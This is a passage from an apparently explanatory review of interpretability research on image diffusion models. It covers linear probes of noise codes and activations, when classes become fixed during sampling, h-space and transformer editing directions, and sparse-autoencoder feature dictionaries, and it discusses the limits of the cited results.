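| CelebA, seven attributes | Highest fifth | 74.3–89.2% | 89.9–97.0% | 99.4–99.9% |
| CelebA, seven attributes | Lowest fifth | 48.9–52.2% | 51.0–56.9% | 61.3–86.4% |

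Part of this gap comes from the labels. A low-confidence image lies near the classifier's boundary between two labels, so even a probe that sees the finished image often disagrees with the classifier. The grouping also depends on the finished image, so it can't help anyone choose a good noise code in advance.

Chen, Wei and colleagues added random noise to the finished faces with the ordinary noising formula, to separate the sampler's contribution from the effect of the noise level. At the highest noise level, probes predicted smiling from these states with 50.4% accuracy, which is close to chance. Probes predicted smiling more accurately from the DDIM states at high and intermediate noise, by up to 14.4 percentage points. They also predicted whether the face was male more accurately from the DDIM states, but by a smaller margin.

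This difference is expected, because deterministic sampling ties each code closely to the pixels of its picture. A convolutional network could recognise a digit from a distorted, noise-like version of its shape, so accuracy could be above chance even if the noise space had no direction for "seven" or "smiling". In a test on digits with stochastic sampling, where the starting noise does not determine the picture, accuracy from the noise no longer varied with the classifier's confidence.

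### Depth and objects in early activations

Researchers had already found that the denoiser's activations reveal much more than its input seems to. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for scene geometry in the first version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained without depth information. They generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each and removed unsuitable ones, leaving 617. One existing vision model marked the main object in each finished image, and another estimated the depth at every pixel. They then trained linear probes to predict these maps from the activations of the denoiser's self-attention layers, which combine information from all parts of the picture.

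They scored the object maps with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the predicted and true areas coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. For depth they used the root-mean-square error, for which lower is better. As a comparison, they probed the activations of the VAE that decodes Stable Diffusion's states into pixels:

| Activations | Object overlap, step 5 | Object overlap, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
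|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

By step 5, the probes located the object almost as well as they ever did. A denoiser with random weights gave an overlap of at most 0.30 and a depth error of at least 0.95 at the last step, so the result depends on what the network had learned.

The denoiser computes its activations from the noisy state, the step number and the text prompt, so they cannot contain information about the finished image that those inputs lack. The experiment shows that the denoiser has converted part of that information into activations that can be read with a weighted sum. The poor result for the VAE suggests that the noisy states themselves were much harder to read.

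Whether information appears "early" in the activations also depends on what they are compared with. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg ran the two vision models on decoded noisy states, and the depth model failed until step 11. The predicted clean image at step 5 would have been a harder comparison, because it is computed from the denoiser's output and may already show the layout to a person or a vision model.

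Later researchers used denoiser activations to classify images, outline objects and match corresponding points across images. Franzese and colleagues extended the probing method to images whose factors were known exactly and compared the probes' results with a direct test of when each factor becomes fixed.

### When the class of an image becomes fixed

*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) introduced a direct test as part of a theory of when a run commits to a class. The test runs a stochastic sampler to some noise level, makes two copies of the partly finished image, and continues each with its own random noise. If the state does not yet favor either of two equally common classes, the copies end in the same class about half the time. If the state implies an 80% chance of one class, they agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Once the class is fixed,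 they always agree.

Biroli and colleagues call the change from one regime to the other speciation. Their formula assumes two clearly distinct classes that differ mainly along the first principal component of the data, whose variance Λ is much larger than the others. The noise hides the difference between the classes as long as its variance, 1 − ᾱ_t, exceeds the signal's variance along this component, ᾱ_t·Λ. For large Λ, the two become similar when ᾱ_t is already close to zero, which gives the condition

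ᾱ_t · Λ = 1

In the paper's own time variable, ᾱ_t = e^(−2t), so the speciation time is t_S = ½ ln Λ.

For a set of panda and seashore photographs at 16 × 16 pixels, Λ is 3.05 and the condition gives ᾱ_t = 0.33. At 32 × 32 pixels, Λ is 12.11 and ᾱ_t is 0.08. The larger photographs have four times as many pixels carrying the overall difference between a panda and a seashore, so their class becomes fixed at a higher noise level, earlier in sampling.

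The team tested the formula on models trained on five image datasets, each with two classes. They copied states during generation and used a classifier to check whether the copies ended in the same class. For all five datasets, agreement rose from about 50% to nearly 100% around the predicted time. The five curves looked very similar when the team measured time in multiples of t_S.

The change is gradual in real images and becomes sharp only as the number of dimensions goes to infinity. In the theoretical model that Biroli and colleagues solved exactly, about 22% of pairs that split at the speciation time still end in different classes. The value 1 in the condition is a convention, and they note that another number of similar size would work. If two classes differ only in a small detail, such as open or closed eyes, the first principal component is little help in predicting when that difference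 becomes fixed.

Stančević and Ambrogioni explain that in stochastic sampling, the score determines which outcomes are possible and how likely they are, and the fresh noise selects one of them, including its class. They compare this to a game of Twenty Questions in which the person answering has not chosen a word and replies at random, but the questions still narrow the options down to one word. Near a branching point, the score only weakly corrects random movements between the options, so a small random push can decide the outcome. Their analysis assumes a perfectly learned score.

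Deterministic sampling adds no randomness along the way, so the noise code fixes the class from the start. Speciation still applies, because the noisy states at each noise level have the same distribution as in stochastic sampling. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) defines it as the point at which the deterministic part of the reverse process gains additional fixed points, which are states where that part is zero. A small change to the state can still switch the class before this point, but well after it the change has to be large.

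Probes may not be able to read an image's class reliably from a noisy state even after the class is fixed. Biroli and colleagues' condition for when the class becomes fixed gives ᾱ_t = 0.06 for their two-class set from CIFAR-10. Chen, Wei and colleagues probed halfway states with slightly less noise, at ᾱ_t of about 0.09, but accuracy was only 57% even in the most favourable cases. The numbers are not directly comparable, because telling ten classes apart is harder than telling two apart. Still, Chen, Wei and colleagues found that accuracy rose smoothly over the whole process, with no single point at which the class became readable.

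### How information about attributes builds up

A picture has many attributes besides its class, and they become fixed at different times. Franzese and colleagues derived a formula for how much the states reveal about any one of them. Imagine two ideal denoisers, one of which receives the value of the attribute as extra input. If D is the direction in which each would move the state, the information that the states have gained about the attribute by time t is

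½ · E ∫ ‖ D(without the attribute) − D(with the attribute) ‖² ds

where the integral runs from the start of generation to t. (The starting noise could add a further term, but under random noising this is normally zero.) Information therefore builds up fastest while knowing the attribute would change the prediction most.

Franzese and colleagues argue from this that attributes affecting the whole image should emerge before local ones. For example, knowing the colour of the floor changes the prediction for a large area even at high noise, while knowing the colour of a person's shoes changes little until the denoiser can locate the feet. They present this as a qualitative argument and do not derive an exact order from the formula.

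To test it, they trained a diffusion model on the Shapes3D scenes and compared three measurements:

- Linear probes predicted each attribute from the denoiser's activations at 11 noise levels.
- Pairs of denoisers, with and without the attribute as input, gave an estimate of the information in the formula.
- Several copies of a partly generated image continued with different noise, and a classifier checked whether they ended with the same attribute.

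All three gave similar results. Floor colour, wall colour and object shape emerged earlier than other attributes, and the copies began to match on an attribute at about the noise level where probes could read it. The floor and walls fit the explanation well because they cover much of the image, but shape fits less well because the object is much smaller. The probes had only 246 training images and 371 test images, so small differences in when they could read each attribute are uncertain.

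Attributes that affect more of the picture appear earlier in generation, much as noise erases weak variation first. This makes the timing predictable, but it doesn't mean that each attribute has its own place in the noisy state.

### What probes cannot show

A probe's accuracy depends on how much computation it can do. A probe that runs a deterministic sampler from the noise code to the finished image, then applies the classifier that labels the image, always predicts the right label. Chen, Wei and colleagues prove that every state on a deterministic path, including the noise code, contains all the information about the final label, so they measure what a particular network can extract.

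The probes were much less powerful than the full sampler, but they could still have learned to do some of its computation. On CIFAR-10, each was an 18-layer network trained on 30,000 states with known labels. Shuffling the labels rules out memorisation, and comparing the states with randomly noised images rules out an effect of noise level alone. Neither control separates the accuracy that comes from the noise code's organisation from the accuracy that comes from the probe's computation. Comparing these probes with linear ones on the same codes would help to separate them.

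Low accuracy is equally ambiguous. For the faces classified with the least confidence, accuracy from the noise code was close to 50%, although the code fully determined every attribute.

A linear probe is less prone to this problem because it can only compute a weighted sum of activations. But the denoiser may compute a property without using it to generate the picture. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge that high probe accuracy doesn't show a causal role, and they tested for one by changing the activations until the probe placed the main object somewhere else. In the resulting images, the median overlap between the object and its intended new position was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited images.

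The edits worked when they covered the first five steps. At later steps, the probes located the object at least as accurately, but editing the activations no longer moved it effectively.

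## Experiments that edit the denoiser's internal activations

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg moved the main object in a picture by changing the denoiser's activations early in generation. Such edits can also change an object's appearance. The best-known example is *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2023), which added smiles to photographs of people and dogs without retraining the model.

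The semantic space in Kwon and colleagues' title is h-space, the activations at the narrowest layer of a U-Net denoiser. Luo's complaint that diffusion latents are not interpretable was about the noisy states, so the title does not contradict it. Kwon and colleagues make the same distinction, and they note that adjusting x_T to match a text description gives distorted or incorrect images.

### Why a shifted noise estimate has little effect

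To edit a photograph, these experiments invert it and then regenerate it with the DDIM update. That update adds an image term, √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂_0, to a noise term, √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε̂. Both terms depend on the same noise estimate, ε̂, because x̂_0 is computed by subtracting the estimated noise from x_t and rescaling the result.

An obvious way to edit the picture is to add a shift Δ to ε̂ at each step. This lowers the image term and raises the noise term, so x_{t−1} changes by only

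( √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) − √(1 − ᾱ_t)/√α_t ) · Δ

With ᾱ_t = 0.5 and α_t = 0.99, the bracket is 0.704 − 0.711, or about −0.007. Kwon and colleagues prove that the change is negligible when a single step adds little noise. When they added random noise to ε̂ in both terms, the finished image looked almost the same.

The proof covers only one step, and its conclusion does not extend to a whole run. Collecting the terms of the ordinary DDIM update shows that the same small bracketed factor multiplies the entire noise estimate ε̂. The denoiser's normal contribution to each step is therefore just as small, yet over hundreds of steps it produces a picture. A shift in a consistent direction can add up in the same way, while shifts that vary randomly from step to step would mostly average out.

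Later experiments support this reading. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues edited activations in a way that affected both terms, and the edits still worked. Changing only the image term made the edits stronger, but a larger shift in both terms gave very similar pictures.

### The asymmetric update

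Kwon and colleagues avoid the cancellation by using the shifted estimate in the image term only:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂_0(edited) + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε̂(original)

In the example above, the shift now changes x_{t−1} by about 0.71Δ, a hundred times as much as before. This requires running the denoiser a second time at every edited step.

Training finds the shift using CLIP, which represents images and texts as vectors, so the change from "face" to "smiling face" has a direction. It adjusts the shift until the change from the original predicted image to the edited one points in the same direction. A penalty on pixel differences helps keep the rest of the picture unchanged.

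Shifts of ε̂ found by this method could add an attribute to the image used to find them, but they distorted other images. Kwon and colleagues therefore instead added the shift to activations inside the network, h_t, from which the later layers compute ε̂. In a U-Net, skip connections carry activations from the shrinking half straight to the enlarging half. Kwon and colleagues chose the narrowest layer because it has the smallest grid and no skip connection feeds directly into it.

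Shifts in the first six layers hardly changed the picture. Shifts in the layers just before and after the narrowest one produced the desired changes but were hard to tune, and shifts in later layers caused severe artefacts.

For most of the results, a small network computes the shift from h_t and the step number, instead of one fixed vector being added to every image. The network is trained on 1,000 images for each attribute. The edits cover only the noisier steps. For a smile, they stop at about step 513 of 1,000, counting down from pure noise.

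### Tests of the claimed properties

Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space has several properties that make a space suitable for editing. They tested each one by comparing pictures:

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same effect on every image | Find a smile shift for one face and apply it to others | The other faces smile |
| Linearity | Multiply the smile shift by various factors | The smile changes gradually, even for negative factors absent from training |
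| Additivity | Add the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" | The picture shows all the changes together |
| Robustness | Add a random vector as long as the smile shift | The picture stays realistic and changes little |
| Consistency over steps | Use one average shift for all images and all edited steps | Results are similar, with occasional small differences, for example in hair |

The first and fourth tests included a comparison with shifts of ε̂, which distorted the pictures. But all five results rest on selected examples, with no measurement of how often the property holds.

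Other results in the paper show where these properties weaken. The average shift works less well for attributes outside the training data, such as the look of a Pixar character, which require edits at later steps. Each step's own shift also differs more from the average as generation proceeds. With a model trained on ImageNet, a single orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange had different representations, so the researchers had to collect similar images before they could learn a direction. Edits therefore have a more consistent effect across centred portraits than across varied photographs.

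Robustness may also mean only that most directions in h-space have little influence on the output. Haas and colleagues found that small random shifts barely changed the image and larger ones quickly degraded it, but Kwon and colleagues show realistic and varied images after tripling the length of a random shift. Both groups agree that a random direction is not a useful control.

### The comparison with DiffusionCLIP

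In the main quantitative test, 80 participants compared h-space edits with edits from DiffusionCLIP, an earlier method that retrains the whole diffusion model for each attribute. They judged 40 sets of images. The table gives the share of votes for the h-space edits, and the rest went to DiffusionCLIP.

| Images | Better quality | More natural attribute | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, familiar attributes (smiling, sad) | 98.36% | 88.13% | 94.92% |
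| Faces, unseen attributes (Pixar, Neanderthal) | 71.56% | 59.84% | 63.13% |
| Churches (department store, ancient, wooden) | 73.19% | 71.81% | 76.81% |

The most lopsided result, 98.36% to 1.64%, is the most open to question. DiffusionCLIP's developers had not released models for smiling and sad faces, so Kwon and colleagues trained them themselves. They report tuning these models carefully, but weak ones would inflate the margin. For the unseen attributes and the churches, they used the developers' models, and the h-space edits won by much less.

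Kwon and colleagues also measured how well the outlines of facial features matched before and after each edit. DiffusionCLIP scored higher for all five face attributes they tested, for example 89.9% against 76.5% for the Pixar edit. They attribute their method's lower scores to desirable changes of shape. That is plausible for a cartoon face but less so for a tan, which should hardly change the outlines. DiffusionCLIP led on that edit too, by 92.9% to 85.7%.

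People in the study usually preferred the edited pictures. The study was not designed to test whether h-space is linear or whether a direction has the same effect on every image.

### Directions found with and without labels

These edits use CLIP to find a direction for a chosen attribute, so they do not show which directions the activations vary along most. Haas and colleagues looked for such directions in a diffusion model trained on celebrity faces. They generated many images, recorded h_t at every step and applied principal component analysis to each step separately. They then joined each set of matching components across steps into a single direction. Several leading directions changed pose, gender, age or smile. A person still had to look at the edited images to identify what each direction changed.

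These components mostly capture changes to the whole face. To find changes to smaller parts of the face, Haas and colleagues computed, for a single image, which small changes to h_t alter the predicted clean image most. These are the leading directions of the Jacobian of ε̂ with respect to h_t. For this model, the matrix would have 196,608 × 32,768 entries, more than 6 billion, so they used an iterative method that finds the directions without storing the matrix. Some of these directions opened or closed the eyes, and others raised the eyebrows. Directions found on one face had similar effects on other faces.

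Both methods gave less interpretable directions in models of churches and bedrooms. Faces in the usual data sets are centred and aligned, so the mouth is always in roughly the same place. This makes it easier for one vector to have the same effect on many images. *FLUID* (2025) also works on faces, using h-space shifts to disguise a person's identity.

With labels, finding a direction is simpler. Haas and colleagues averaged the h-space activations of faces with an attribute and subtracted the average for faces without it. They then did the same with the noise code x_T. Finding a smile direction in h-space took only a few labelled examples. Under deterministic sampling, this model's x_T also had a usable smile direction, but getting a similar result took more than 200 examples.

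Directions found from labels often change more than one attribute. If older people in the data wear glasses more often, the glasses direction will include some ageing. Haas and colleagues correct for this by removing from one direction v₁ the part that points along another, v₂:

v₁ − ( v₁·v₂ / ‖v₂‖² ) · v₂

The correction was tested by editing 100 random faces, and the experiment was repeated ten times. CLIP was used to measure the change in five attributes. The table compares the intended change with the largest unintended one.

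| Edit | Intended, before correction | Largest side effect, before | Intended, after correction | Largest side effect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

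Before the correction, the glasses direction changed age twice as much as it changed glasses. Afterwards, the intended change was the largest in every row, though only barely for glasses. CLIP's scores for different attributes may not be on the same scale, so the drop in side effects is more informative than comparisons within a row. The correction also requires someone to name the unwanted attributes first. These results are evidence that h-space can be edited linearly, but not that it is disentangled.

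### Local directions in the noisy state

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, edit the noisy state x_t itself but use h-space to choose the direction. They compute the Jacobian J of the activations h_t with respect to x_t, which describes how the activations respond to small changes in the state. They define the length of a small step v as ‖J·v‖, the size of the resulting change in the activations. Singular value decomposition of J gives perpendicular directions in x_t, ranked by their effect on the activations, and they keep the top 50.

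An edit works as follows:

1. Invert a photograph to its noise code.
2. Run the deterministic sampler to a chosen step.
3. Move x_t once, using one of the directions found there.
4. Let the sampler finish without further changes.

Adding the direction v directly to x_t sometimes left noise in the picture. Park and colleagues got cleaner results by adding a multiple of ε̂(x_t + v) − ε̂(x_t), the change that v causes in the noise estimate. They say they do not yet understand why this helps.

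Edits made at pure noise changed broad attributes such as age or species, while edits made 60% of the way to pure noise changed details such as expression or nose colour. Edits along random directions severely distorted the images. But when the researchers kept only the part of a random direction that lay within the span of the 50 directions they had found, the edit changed the pose without distortion. This is good evidence that the results depend on the chosen directions, and not only on the sampler's usual order from layout to detail.

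However, each direction is specific to a particular state. To reuse one on another image, Park and colleagues converted it to a change in h-space, projected that change onto the other image's leading directions and converted the result back. This worked at pure noise but gave unsatisfactory edits at the 60% level. That is consistent with measurements on 15 images, in which the sets of leading directions differed more between images as generation proceeded.

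The directions also depend on the text prompt. With the prompt "lion", all the leading directions in Stable Diffusion made the picture more like a lion. Some edits were entangled, so that adding a beard turned a woman into a man. Some directions in Stable Diffusion also caused abrupt changes.

These results do not contradict the proof by Karczewski and colleagues that shortest paths between noise codes decode to blends of the two images. Their pullback metric measures pixel-by-pixel change in the finished image, whereas the metric here measures change in h-space. Suppose h-space captured only the brightness of a two-pixel picture, h = x₁ + x₂. The direction with the greatest effect would be (0.71, 0.71), which brightens both pixels, and a change in contrast alone would have length zero. Any path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along which brightness never fell would have length 2, however much the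 contrast varied, so the straight blend would be one of many equally short paths.

Another difference is that the proof concerns the shortest path between two distant points, while Park and colleagues look for the small step from a single point that has the greatest effect. A metric can be informative about such small steps even when its long paths are uninformative.

### Directions tied to text prompts

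Someone has to inspect the directions found with principal components or Jacobians, which makes it slow to survey what a model has learned. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) instead gives Stable Diffusion a text prompt and records the activations at the narrowest layer, so each vector comes with a description. It then compares the vectors for different prompts.

Activations recorded during ordinary generation worked poorly because they were noisy and varied from step to step. Zeng and colleagues therefore added a latent consistency model, a modification that trains the network to predict the finished image in a single step, and took the activations from that step. This qualifies the claim of consistency over steps, because a shift that adds a smile can be nearly the same at every step even though the activations it is added to vary.

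To measure gender associations, they compared a neutral prompt, such as one describing a doctor, with versions that specify a female or a male doctor. The bias score is the neutral vector's distance from the female version minus its distance from the male one, so a positive score means the neutral vector is closer to the male one. They then generated images from the neutral prompts and used CLIP to classify the people in them. The table gives some results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

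| Profession | Bias score | Images classified as female |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58.3% |
| Scientist | 0.0088 | 41.7% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 11.7% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45.0% |
| Engineer | 0.0394 | 1.7% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 1.7% |

Across all ten professions in the study, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.83. The score predicts the general pattern but can be wrong about individual professions. For example, "doctor" has a more male score than "chef", although the model generated women about four times as often for "doctor" as for "chef".

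Scores from other wordings, such as "a doctor who is a woman", also correlated with the original scores, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.92. In the larger Stable Diffusion XL, the correlations for some wordings were as low as 0.50.

The vectors can also reveal associations that researchers hadn't set out to test. When Zeng and colleagues grouped the vectors for 24,700 food captions, the only thing one group had in common was square plates, and another group contained rectangular plates. They also edited images by adding the vector for a woman's portrait and subtracting the one for a man's, which turned a king, a farmer and a scientist into women. The resulting directions also worked in the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5.

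The edits show that the vectors influence the picture. It is less clear how much of the measured association comes from the denoiser, because its input at the first step is noise plus the encoded prompt, and the text encoder may already place "pilot" closer to "man". Comparing the scores with distances between the encoded prompts would help separate the two sources.

### Size and completeness

A VAE's latent space gives a compact code that determines the picture, whereas the h-space activations from a full run can contain more numbers than the picture itself. In the celebrity-face model that Haas and colleagues used, the activations at one step form a grid of 8 × 8 positions with 512 values each, or 32,768 numbers, which is a sixth of the image's 196,608. The network computes new activations at every step, so six steps produce as many numbers as the image, and a 40-step run produces about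 1.3 million.

In latent diffusion, the layer's activations contain more numbers than the noisy state, even at a single step. Zeng and colleagues give their size as 1280 × 8 × 8 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, or 81,920 numbers, which is five times the size of the state. For Stable Diffusion XL, the size is 1280 × 32 × 32, or about 1.3 million numbers. The layer is narrow only in that its grid has few positions.

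An edit can still be described compactly, because one averaged vector may work at all steps and on many faces. That makes h-space convenient for changing an existing picture, but the vector describes only the change, not the picture itself.

Haas and colleagues swapped the h-space activations of two generated faces at every step while keeping each face's starting noise and all later random noise. High-level attributes such as gender switched, but the backgrounds stayed the same, so they conclude that h-space is "not a complete latent representation".

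In a similar test on inverted photographs, Jeong, Kwon and Uh, in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, replaced the activations of one photograph with those of a second. The resulting images showed the person from the second photograph with the colours and background of the first, but they were severely distorted.

They traced the distortion to the skip connections, which still carried activations from the first photograph. Within a single image, the lengths of the h-space vector and the matching skip-connection vector had a correlation of roughly 0.3 or more, which was much stronger near pure noise. The correlation was close to zero when the vectors came from different images. Blending the two sets of activations spherically, after giving them the same length, reduced the artefacts. The layers after the bottleneck evidently need activations that fit those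 from the skip connections, so h-space is not a self-contained code that can be exchanged freely.

H-space also has no known distribution, like a VAE's prior, that would indicate which activations are unusual. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, where they trained one network to propose directions and a second to identify from the images which direction the first had used and how far it had moved. When the only constraint was a penalty on pixel differences, the first network turned every handwritten digit into a fixed, meaningless pattern, which made the directions easy to recognise. Without a prior to keep the shifts within a normal range, the team added a third network that penalised unrealistic images.

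The denoiser computes h_t from its inputs, so h_t is not formally a latent variable of the diffusion model. Under deterministic sampling, the edited image depends on both x_T and the shifts added to the activations.

### Transformer denoisers

Much of this research depends on the U-Net's shape, but many newer image generators use transformers. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that a diffusion transformer cuts the noisy state into patches and passes them as a sequence through a stack of similar blocks. The sequence stays the same length throughout, so the transformer has no narrowest layer to serve as h-space. Park and colleagues leave open whether transformer activations have a similar geometry, and Zeng and colleagues list their reliance on the U-Net bottleneck as a limitation.

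The term "h-space" is now used more loosely, even for U-Nets. *CASL* (2026) uses it for the activations of any chosen layer and applies an asymmetric edit to sparse features of those activations. The next section explains sparse features.

The best evidence that similar edits work in transformers comes from Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2024), in *FluxSpace*, who edited the outputs of attention layers in FLUX.1-dev. At each of these layers, they compute the output a for the original prompt, the output e for an edit prompt such as "eyeglasses", and the output n for an empty prompt. They remove from e the part that points along n, then add a multiple of the rest to a:

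a + λ · ( e − (e·n / ‖n‖²) · n )

Raising λ strengthens the edit gradually. The method added smiles and glasses, changed people's ages and turned cars into trucks, all without retraining.

This is weaker evidence for a semantic space than the fixed directions in h-space are. The vector depends on the noisy state, so the method recomputes it for each image, layer and step. A mask also confines the change to the parts of the image that respond most to the edit prompt, which accounts for some of the precision. The edits show that attention outputs for different prompts can be added together with sensible results, but not that a single "eyeglasses" vector would work on every face.

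Another experiment suggests that no single layer in a transformer plays the role that Kwon and colleagues gave to the bottleneck. In *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, Schaerf (2025) generated two images in parallel and inserted one layer's activations from the first into the second at every step, repeating this for each layer. No layer determined the whole image. In almost all the models tested, including the transformers Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, some layers mainly affected the image's structure, others its content, and others its colours and surface details.

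The position of the influential layers also varied between U-Nets. In Stable Diffusion XL they were at the bottleneck and just after it, but in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 they were before the bottleneck. So the layer that worked best for Kwon and colleagues may not be the best choice even in other U-Nets.

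## Feature dictionaries, circuits and verbal descriptions of activations

Researchers looking for an editing direction in h-space had to name an attribute in advance or inspect edited pictures one direction at a time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can list many of a layer's features at once. An SAE is a small network, trained on the denoiser's activations, that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The method became popular in research on language models, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

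### One position in one layer at one step

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four steps. Of the 11 blocks that bring in the text prompt, they chose the four that affected the picture most and trained a separate dictionary for each. The activations in these blocks form a 16 × 16 grid, with a vector of 1,280 numbers at each position. Each training example is the update vector that one block adds at one position during one step. With 1.5 million prompts and one step per image, each block supplied 384 million examples.

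The autoencoder computes a coefficient for every feature in the dictionary and sets all but the k largest to zero:

s = TopK( E·(u − b) + c )

It then rebuilds the update from the features that remain:

û = b + s₁·f₁ + s₂·f₂ + … + s_m·f_m

Training adjusts the matrix E, the offsets b and c, and the feature vectors f₁ to f_m to minimise the squared error ‖u − û‖². Surkov and colleagues' best dictionaries had 5,120 features, with 160 active at each position.

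A dictionary with more features than the vector has numbers allows shorter descriptions. If the dictionary contains only the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), describing the vector (2, 2) requires both. If it also contains (0.71, 0.71), then 2.83 times that feature is enough. Training therefore favours features for combinations that occur often, and researchers hope that these features match things a person would name.

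A sparse code makes each vector easier to describe, but the code for a whole image can contain more non-zero numbers than the noisy state has values. In SDXL Turbo, the noisy state of a 512 × 512 image has 16,384 values. With 160 active features at each of 256 positions, the code for one block has up to 40,960 non-zero values.

### Switching features on and off

To test what a feature does, Surkov and colleagues add its vector to the block's update and let the rest of the denoiser run as usual:

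u′ = u + A·f

The number A sets the strength at each position and is zero outside the chosen region. A negative value weakens the feature. Because the edit changes the original update and not its reconstruction, everything the dictionary did not capture stays in place.

Many diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, which runs the denoiser with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference between the two outputs. Adding a feature to both runs mostly cancels its effect, so Surkov and colleagues add it to the prompted run and subtract it from the unprompted one.

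They also built a benchmark, RIEBench, from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig" and "a cute little bunny". Both images start from the same noise, and a segmentation model marks the two animals. They then regenerate one animal while subtracting some of its features inside the marked area and adding some of the other's. A good transfer brings the image closer to the other prompt, as measured by CLIP, while changing it little, as measured by LPIPS.

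Across nine kinds of edit and 296 pairs, the SAE features allowed finer control than the network's own neurons or transferring the whole update. One block worked best for adding, removing or changing objects, and another for changing colour, background or style.

The researchers had checked every pair by hand to confirm that both images showed the right content and were segmented correctly, so the results exclude failures of the model or the segmentation. The benchmark can also move many features together. It shows that the dictionary contains the relevant content in a form researchers can transfer, but not what any single feature means.

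### Naming features

The features in a dictionary are identified only by number. Researchers usually name one by describing what the images that activate it most have in common. *CASL* argues that this works less well for images than for text. A smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together, so the same smiling faces could activate a feature for any of the three.

*CASL* starts from a concept that a person has chosen. It trains a linear map from the sparse code to an edit that adds the concept, then keeps the features with the largest weights. For smiles, the ratio of intended to unintended change was 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the h-space method of Kwon and colleagues, but both figures have standard deviations above 2. Because this approach finds features only for known concepts, it does not discover what else the layer represents.

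Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, automated the naming of features instead. They gave a vision-language model the top images for a feature, with the active regions in blue, and prompted it to describe what the images had in common. They then used the same model to check whether individual images fitted the description. By this measure, SAE features were generally more interpretable than the neurons of FLUX.1 Schnell, although a few neurons scored extremely well.

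The score can miss differences in what features represent. Shabalin and colleagues also tested a dictionary whose entries are activation vectors copied from the training data. It scored about as well as the SAE, but when they inspected the features, they found that the copied vectors mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the SAE features represented objects such as hats and faces. They warn that their procedure may reward simple properties like colour, and they leave testing this to future work.

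A stricter check would be to train a dictionary on a denoiser with random weights, which has learned nothing about images. Heap and colleagues did this for language models in 2025 and found that random networks produced features with naming scores similar to those from trained networks. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg used a random denoiser as a control for their linear probes, but none of the dictionary comparisons described here includes one. Comparing features with neurons shows that dictionary features are easier to name, but not how much of that advantage comes from what the denoiser learned.

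### Dead features and reconstruction error

A dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well while using almost none of its features. Shabalin and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter transformer. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. More than 99% of the features were dead, meaning they almost never activated, yet such dictionaries could still explain over 60% of the variance.

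Many features were dead because most of the variance lay along a few dozen directions, and features for other directions did little to reduce the squared error. Rescaling all principal components to equal variance before training reduced the share of dead features to below 30%. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary covers what a layer represents.

The surviving features often changed the picture to match their names, but only when the prompt was related to the feature. A feature for anime style worked with the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect with "A person". Subtracting features removed small details at most. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that features may work only near certain images, much as Kwon and colleagues needed similar images to learn a direction in an ImageNet model.

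### Which layers contain which details

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) used dictionaries to compare layers. They added a small amount of noise to photographs and ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them with an empty prompt. Each training example was the average activation over all positions in an image, so the features can't show where something is.

On photographs of cats and dogs, features at the U-Net's bottleneck grouped animals in similar positions, such as dogs in profile. Features from a later layer grouped animals by breed, and features from the next layer grouped textures such as grass. In a diffusion transformer, the middle blocks gave the most breed-specific features, and Kim and colleagues found no groups based on position.

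To measure how closely a feature follows one class, they took the standard deviation of the class labels among its ten strongest images, where lower is better. The breed layer scored 8.59 and the bottleneck 9.48. The description implies that the labels are the numbers assigned to the breeds. If so, the score depends on an arbitrary order, and a feature split evenly between breeds 1 and 2 would score far better than one split between breeds 1 and 37. Ten random images from 37 equally common breeds would score about 10, so even the best layer is not much better than chance.

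Kim and colleagues' other evidence is stronger. A small classifier trained directly on the activations identified the breed in 88.6% of test photographs from the later layer and 70.0% from the bottleneck. GPT-4o rated 47 of 100 features in the later layer as fine-grained, compared with 25 at the bottleneck. Both results support the difference between layers, but the classifier result, which is the more reliable, does not use the dictionary. The researchers did not switch features on or off, so their study shows only what the features correlate with.

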